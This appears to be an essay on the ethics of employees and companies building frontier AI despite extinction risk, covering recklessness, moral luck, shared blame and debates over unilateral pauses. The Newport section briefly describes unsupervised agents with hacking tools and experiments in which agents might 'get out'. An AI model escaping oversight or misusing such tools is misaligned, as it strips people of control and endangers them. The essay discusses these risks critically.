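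Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns tasks by trial and error, because this can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. So even two companies that say they want a limit have not found one as clear as the one Berg and his colleagues set in 1974.

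David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The charge is plausible because a large company can afford evaluators and legal staff that a small one cannot. Rules that slowed everybody equally would also keep the current leaders in front. But Amodei's main restrictions would fall on the leading companies, and competitors who want to stop may need the government's help because each may fear that the others will cheat, and an agreement among themselves might break competition law.

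Critics and supporters can both test the charge of regulatory capture against the details of a law. It looks more like capture if small companies have to pay for assessments that suit only the largest models, or if existing models are exempt, and less like it if the company proposing the law would lose the most by it. Calling for a law that may never pass requires little sacrifice, so leaders can also show that they mean what they say by accepting some of its burdens before they have to, for instance by letting independent evaluators stop a launch.

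### Conditions for staying

Most people in the engineer's position stay, at least for a while. Knowing the risk may not be enough to make them leave when they should. Mudd (2026), in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, recalls the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people can make things whose effects they cannot imagine, a problem he called the "Promethean gap". Someone can know that there is a 10% chance of extinction and feel nothing in particular about it, especially after repeating it in meetings for three years. The engineer therefore has reason to decide in advance what would make her leave, while the question still feels serious.

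She should write down her limits and date them. Each limit should be an event that other people could observe, such as a launch without outside testing, or managers overruling the safety team for a second time. "I will leave if this becomes too dangerous" is useless, because she can always say that it hasn't yet. She should also write down why she joined. If she came because a reckless rival was about to finish first, and the rival gives up, she is in Rotblat's position at the end of 1944. The limits aren't working if she keeps rewriting them just before the company reaches them. New evidence can justify a change, but she should be suspicious if every change lets her stay.

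Employees also need to limit how far they rely on a company's promises. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. An employee who had joined because of that promise could have checked each quarter whether the company was keeping it.

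A worker can negotiate her freedom to speak most easily before she accepts the job, and she should read the leaving agreement as carefully as the contract. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's equity and released former staff from the promise. A company can reasonably keep its designs and security measures secret, but it is a bad sign if it also forbids staff to say they are worried. Other bad signs are that colleagues who used to argue in writing now do so only in person, and that managers will not explain dismissals, even to the person dismissed.

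She also needs enough money to leave. She could resign without another job if she had a year's living expenses in cash, but not if she were relying on unvested shares to pay her mortgage. Coxon left two months before his options vested, but most people in his place would be tempted to wait. If her shares vest every three months, she can keep putting off leaving until the next payment without ever deciding to stay. She can avoid this by choosing a date to review her decision that is unrelated to the payments. If she works out how a delayed launch would affect the share price before she considers whether the delay is necessary, money is already affecting her judgement.

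Finally, she should give her list to somebody outside the company who owns none of its shares and is willing to annoy her. A friend who hopes to work there is a poor choice. The adviser does not need to understand the technology or hear any secrets, only to ask every few months whether anything on the list has happened and what she did about it. If she starts cancelling these conversations, or explaining everything by saying that an outsider could not understand, she should take that as seriously as a failed safety test.

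## Judging those who took part

If the engineer stays until the launch, other people will have to judge her. Even if the project was wrong, she may have an excuse. Aristotle thought that force and ignorance can each excuse a person, and modern philosophers have kept both ideas as conditions for blame. The *control condition* is that she could have acted differently without an unreasonable sacrifice. The *knowledge condition* is that she knew what her act might lead to, or should have known.

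After a technological disaster, the most common excuse is that nobody knew. The American chemist Thomas Midgley could have used it for chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants, but not for leaded petrol. In 1928 his team found that a chlorofluorocarbon made a good refrigerant, and it replaced gases that had poisoned people in their homes. Scientists did not discover until 1974, thirty years after Midgley's death, that such chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. His work on leaded petrol came earlier. He spent part of 1923 recovering from lead poisoning, and in October 1924, just after the lead additive had killed workers at a refinery, he washed his hands in it in front of reporters to show that it was safe.

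The engineer's position is closer to the one Midgley was in with lead. She puts the chance of extinction at 10%, so she could not claim that she did not know of the danger. Nolan quotes Samuel Marks's public statement that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction", so many people at AI companies have lost this excuse too. The engineer can still say that she expected the project to go well, and her figures would justify that expectation. This answers an accusation that she knowingly killed people, but not an accusation of recklessness.

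### The test of recklessness

The best-known definition of recklessness comes from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on in their criminal laws. Under the code, a person is reckless if she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in her situation. The definition is useful here as a careful statement of a moral idea, whether or not she would be prosecuted.

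The engineer is certainly conscious of the risk, but she can still be disregarding it even if she worries about it every day. A driver who speeds past a school while worrying about the children is still disregarding the danger. A safety researcher has a better defence against this charge if her own work only reduces the danger.

The code sets no minimum probability for a "substantial" risk, and a small chance of a terrible harm can be enough. The project's 10% chance of killing everyone easily qualifies. Even if only the engineer's own contribution should count, raising the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would cause 80,000 expected deaths.

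The whole dispute is about the remaining word, "unjustifiable". The code's drafters gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably be fatal, because the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon consciously takes a very large risk but is not reckless. The engineer's defenders think she is like the surgeon, and her critics think she is like the driver. The definition can't settle this, because the answer depends on the earlier questions about rights, consent, the value of waiting and what her rivals would do.

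On the usual reading of the definition, the accused has to be aware of the risk, but the jury decides whether it was justifiable, so she cannot clear herself just by sincerely believing that it was. Following her industry's usual practice is no defence either. In 1932 an American court heard the case of two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to take precautions.

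The code also lets people defend some crimes as the lesser evil, which resembles the argument that a careful company should build the technology before a careless one does. But someone accused of a crime of recklessness loses this defence if she recklessly caused the emergency. By analogy, a company that joined an existing race could use the argument more easily than one that started it.

### Not knowing and not wanting to know

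One of the engineer's colleagues works on the same system but has never read anything about its dangers. When asked, he puts the risk at one in a million. Placani and Broadhead explain that, on the subjective interpretation, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and that without limits on which beliefs are rational, there could be as many estimates of a risk as there are people. If recklessness depends on what a person believes, the colleague is not reckless. But it would be strange if he were less to blame than the engineer because he had made less effort to learn about the dangers.

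The mathematician W. K. Clifford described a similar person in 1877. A shipowner is about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. He has doubts about whether it is seaworthy, but repairs would be expensive, so he reminds himself how many storms it has survived and talks himself into trusting it. The ship sinks with everyone aboard, and he collects the insurance. Clifford thought the owner's belief was sincere but that he was still guilty of the deaths, because he had acquired the belief by stifling his doubts.

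Holly Smith, the philosopher who invented Harry and his patient with a tremor, gave a less sinister example in 1983. A doctor treats a premature baby with too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He does not know the danger because he has not read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith asked whether he is to blame for the injury or only for neglecting his reading. The answer matters to the engineer's colleague, because failing to read an article seems a small fault compared with helping to endanger everyone.

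Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have argued that people who took part without realising it was wrong are rarely to blame. On their view, a person is blameworthy for acting in ignorance only if she is blameworthy for being ignorant. If she did not realise that she ought to find out more, she must be to blame for that ignorance too, and so on, back to a moment when she knowingly did wrong. Few people have such a moment in their past, and outsiders can almost never identify one.

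Their argument works better for someone who never came across the warnings than for someone who avoided them, because a person who closes an article for fear that it will convince her has knowingly made a choice. In 2026 it would be hard to work at a leading AI company without coming across the arguments. An engineer who has studied the case for danger and finds it weak, as Newport does, may be mistaken, but she has not avoided the warnings.

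### Pressure, sincerity and good intentions

Pressure can excuse a person by leaving her too little control. The Model Penal Code excuses someone who gives in to a threat of unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted, and the threat of losing a salary falls far short of that. Ordinary morality is more forgiving, and an engineer whose visa depends on her job, or whose child needs the company's health insurance, deserves less blame for staying than one with savings and other job offers. This excuse weakens with time, because someone who cannot afford to leave in January can spend the year looking for other work.

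Companies also defend themselves by citing pressure. Nolan reports that Marks said they keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The fear might justify what they do if it is well founded. Commercial pressure cannot justify it, and it is a poor excuse because a company that loses its customers does not go hungry, as a person without income might.

An engineer may also have thought hard about the morality of her work and reached the wrong conclusion. Rosen doubts, for example, that we can blame an ancient Hittite lord for owning slaves if he has never met anyone who thinks slavery is wrong. Elizabeth Harman replied in 2011 that false moral beliefs do not excuse people, because someone with sincere beliefs can still be at fault for not caring enough about those she wrongs.

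Harman's reply is convincing about slavery, where the lord saw his victims every day. It is harder to apply to taking a 10% risk that might save many lives, because careful people disagree about how to weigh the risk against the benefit. An engineer who reached her conclusion after looking for the best objections deserves some charity. She deserves less if she would reject the same reasoning from a competitor, such as the claim that a company may take the risk because it means well.

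People often overestimate how far good intentions excuse someone who works on a technology she knows might do irreversible harm. A person can be reckless without intending harm. In a Pennsylvania case of 1946, a 17-year-old named Malone put a bullet in a revolver, held it against a 13-year-old friend and pulled the trigger three times, apparently expecting it not to fire. The friend died, and the court upheld Malone's murder conviction, although nobody thought he had wanted to kill his friend.

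The British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that people resent indifference as well as ill will. If someone treads on my hand, it hurts as much whether he did it by accident or because he didn't care that my hand was there, but I resent him only if he didn't care. The engineer's good intentions show that she bears nobody ill will, but to show that she isn't indifferent, she has to point to what she did because of the danger, such as asking for a delay or giving up a bonus that depended on the launch date.

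### When a problem is "technically sweet"

Some builders find the work so interesting that they never ask whether the risk is justified. Oppenheimer described this at the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance. When people see something "technically sweet", he said, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said it had been that way with the atomic bomb.

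Oppenheimer was explaining why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised the US government against a crash programme to build one, and he signed a statement warning that it might become a weapon of genocide. The best design at the time looked clumsy and might not have worked. In 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better one, and Oppenheimer told the hearing that nobody could argue with it technically.

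The new design was some reason to reconsider, since Soviet physicists might find it too. The Korean War, which had begun in the meantime, was another. But the bomb would still kill as many people, so the warning about genocide still applied. Oppenheimer's account suggests that the beauty of the design ended the argument anyway, though the argument had not been about that.

Rotblat had noticed the same thing at Los Alamos, where the reason people most often gave him for staying was curiosity. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told The New York Times in 2023 that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. The newspaper reported that he had stopped doing so.

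Curiosity is usually a good enough reason to do research, but it cannot justify exposing other people to a risk, because they gain nothing from the engineer's pleasure in solving the problem. It can also keep her from noticing that she has no justification, since people absorbed in their work rarely feel that they have decided anything. She can check for this by imagining that the remaining work is dull. If she would then want to reconsider whether to launch, she has been treating her interest in the problem as a justification.

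### If it turns out well

Suppose the company launches, nobody dies and the technology cures several diseases. The engineer did not know this would happen, so relative to her evidence, launching was as right or wrong as it would have been if everyone had died. Many people would say that the critics were wrong. That may be true in Parfit's fact-relative sense of "ought", because someone who had known the outcome might well have launched.

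Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named the difficulty *moral luck* in two papers in 1976. Nagel observed that people think it fair to judge someone only for what was in her control, yet constantly judge each other for things that were not. A drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement is guilty of something far worse if a pedestrian is there, which he does not control. Nagel did not think people could simply give up either attitude.

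Suppose two teams each release a system they believe has a 10% chance of killing a million people. They have the same evidence, take the same precautions and ignore the same warnings. One system works and the other kills a million people. Clifford and Parfit would have judged the teams alike. Clifford said that his shipowner would have been no less guilty if the ship had arrived safely. The Model Penal Code, however, punishes recklessly killing someone with up to ten years in prison, and recklessly endangering someone who survives with up to one.

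People react differently to a disaster than to a success partly because they treat the outcome as evidence of how careful the team was, which outsiders seldom know. Suppose half of all teams are careful, with a 1% chance of disaster, and half are careless, with a 20% chance. After a disaster, the probability that the team was careless rises from 50% to about 95%. After a success, it falls only to about 45%. So a disaster is a good reason to suspect a team of carelessness, but a success is only weak evidence that it was careful. But this cannot justify blaming the two teams differently, because they are known to be equally reckless.

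The lucky team deserves as much blame as the team whose system killed people, but it has fewer obligations. The other team has to explain itself to the survivors, compensate the injured and help prevent another disaster.

Williams thought that whether a choice was justified could depend on whether it succeeded. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. If anything can justify the painter's choice, it is that he becomes a great artist, and he cannot know beforehand whether he will. In Williams's view, the painter was wrong to go if he turns out to have no talent, but if an injury on the way stops him from painting, nobody learns whether he was right.

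The same distinction applies to success. If the engineer's technology works because her team understood it, the result supports their confidence. If it works because of a property nobody predicted, they were lucky, and the next team that follows their example may not be. Williams added that a great painter's family could still reproach him. People who survived the launch could also reproach the engineer for gambling with their lives, even while they enjoyed the cures.

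Extinction would leave nobody to judge it, so anyone who looks back on a decision to risk it will be looking at a case where people survived. After ten launches, each with a 10% risk of extinction, historians could report a perfect safety record, even though the chance of surviving all ten was only about 35%. Blaming builders only when things go wrong would therefore mean never blaming anyone for causing extinction. People have to judge the decision before the launch, and to do that they need the builders to say publicly how large they think the risk is and why they think it is worth taking.

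### Many hands

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, filled with water and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them had left for the bridge. The captain could not see the doors and assumed they were shut. Managers ashore had turned down requests for a warning light. An official inquiry criticised people at every level of the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed because they could not show that any one senior person was guilty of it.

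The political scientist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, named this the *problem of many hands*. He wanted to judge each official by what she contributed, what she knew and how free she was. He rejected putting all the responsibility on the person at the top, who may have known nothing and often "takes responsibility" without suffering any consequence. He also rejected blaming everyone in the organisation equally, since this treats people who objected like people who gave the orders.

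Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart developed the idea for engineering in a 2015 book. A group can meet all the conditions for blame even if none of its members does. For example, a project's engineers may know about a danger they have no power to remove, while its managers could remove it but do not know about it. Everyone involved then has a genuine excuse, even though the organisation as a whole knew enough and could have acted.

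The gap between those who know about the risks and those who control the work may be smaller than usual at AI companies. If Marks is right that senior staff are the most concerned, the people with the most control also know the most and have the weakest excuses.

| Role | What they control | Their most plausible excuse | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Whether the company exists, and who can stop a launch | Somebody less careful would lead instead | They helped to start the race or fought outside limits |
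| Managers | Deadlines, budgets and what the board hears | They relied on the safety team | They cut the testing short |
| Researchers | How quickly the system becomes more powerful | No one person's work decides the launch | They had rare skills and other job offers |
| Safety staff | What the company knows about the danger | They made the risk smaller | They approved a launch they thought unsafe |
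| Investors | Money, and sometimes seats on the board | They did not understand the technology | The company told them about the danger |

It will become harder for investors to claim they didn't know the risks. Nolan points out that US companies must disclose risks to investors before selling shares to the public, and that for AI companies these may include existential risks. Even so, a venture capitalist on the board bears far more responsibility than a teacher whose pension fund buys a few shares.

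Each person's blame also does not shrink as more people join. Two people who push a boulder onto a road together are not each half as guilty as one person who pushes it alone. Being one of 1,000 staff does not reduce the engineer's blame to a thousandth of the total. She may deserve less blame than the founders because she controls less, and more than the canteen cook because she knows and contributes more.

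### Newport's dilemma

In June 2026 Newport, in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, attacked AI companies for warning about their own products. If the companies believe that their systems might wipe out humanity, he argued, they must stop building them at once and use all their resources to make the others stop. If they don't believe it, he argued, they are frightening millions of people to raise money or impress recruits, and must stop saying it. He thought either kind of behaviour would be "monstrous". *Dear AI Companies*, a summary on his own site, compared them to a carmaker that announces that its trucks may burst into flames and blames less cautious rivals for its own failure to act.

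The comparison is effective, but while a carmaker can end the danger from its trucks by withdrawing them, an AI company might not end the danger from AI by closing. Some people sincerely believe in that danger and also think that one company stopping alone would increase it. In late 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of this view, attacking a strategy he called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), under which worried companies must stop and worried employees must resign whatever their rivals do. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and fears that without one, SURA would ruin the chances of the more careful companies.

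So Newport's two possibilities are not the only ones, and a person can keep building without being a hypocrite. Newport answered the argument about rivals by saying that another person's readiness to do something bad gives nobody the right to do something similar. He added that American biotechnology companies lobbied for limits on human cloning rather than rushing to clone humans before China could. His point about rights is fair, but the example is weaker, because nobody feared that a Chinese clone would kill everyone, so the companies lost little by waiting.

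The existence of the third position does not make it correct. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause is unlikely, but thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that people who hold the position are in effect saying "we are the good guys" and that this permits them to accelerate. He argues that each side in most conflicts believes it is the good one, so people should prefer methods that would still be good if everybody used them.

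The position also depends on facts that its holders can check. They expect the careful company to build a lead over its rivals and use it to work on safety. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month. A company also has options between racing and stopping for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its work on more powerful systems, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if its rivals do not follow. He admits that companies seldom act on evidence as ambiguous as a rival's response. Still, the argument for the third position is incomplete if the person making it has never considered a conditional pause.

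By September Newport was asking for less. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he called on companies to stop developing one kind of AI agent, which runs for days without supervision, has hacking tools and lacks the usual safety checks. He thought they would lose almost no revenue by stopping. If he is right about the revenue, carrying on with such agents is much harder to excuse than staying in business. He has also called OpenAI's experiments before the Hugging Face attack both "reckless" and "negligent". They were reckless if the people running them realised the agents might get out, and negligent if they should have realised but did not.

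If the public blames researchers who admit the danger more than those who keep quiet, researchers will learn to keep quiet, and some will learn not to think about the danger. Evan Hubinger's public estimate of the danger gives people a reason to ask why he still works at Anthropic, but it also gives them information that a more cautious colleague would have withheld. Critics can avoid rewarding silence by asking every senior employee for an estimate and treating a refusal to give one as a fault.

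### The charge against utilitarians

Newport guessed that a belief in salvation through technology explains why these companies take such risks. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) instead blames utilitarianism, which aims to maximise total well-being, whoever enjoys it. If AI systems could be conscious and happy, a universe full of them might contain far more well-being than humanity could. Hendrycks fears that utilitarians at AI companies would therefore accept a risk of human extinction to create such a universe, and he describes their influence as an insider threat.

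Hendrycks's only figures come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. Critch estimated that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and that about 5% accept it because they think AI would be fitter to survive. These are one person's impressions, not survey results. They also cover AI professionals in general, and Hendrycks gives no figures for the staff of particular companies or for the people who decide on launches.

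The rest of Hendrycks's evidence is about connections and opinions. He lists friendships and marriages between people at Anthropic and founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has many utilitarian members. These ties show that people have encountered the ideas, but don't show that they accept the most extreme conclusion anyone has drawn from them. He also quotes people who welcome a future run by AI, but two of the utilitarian-leaning writers have worked at a think tank rather than an AI company, and one of them was comparing rule by AI with rule by a single human dictator. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the Anthropic staff he names would endorse extinction.

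Other evidence suggests that the attitude exists. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution, according to openparliament.ca. But the witness also mentioned money and the belief that somebody else would build AI anyway, neither of which has anything to do with utilitarianism.

Utilitarians also probably don't have more reason to gamble than other people. An AI system that escaped human control might have no happiness, so utilitarians would want to solve the problem of control first. If they count future generations, they also have more reason than most people to accept a long delay. Joe Carlsmith, who came to Anthropic from a funder closely linked to effective altruism, would prefer to wait.

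Hendrycks has a stronger case when he says that a small group should not impose its moral theory on everyone else, though this applies equally to people who gamble for profit or national power. To test his main charge, someone would have to ask staff at these companies, anonymously, what risk of extinction they would accept and for what benefit, then check whether the utilitarians would accept more risk than their colleagues.
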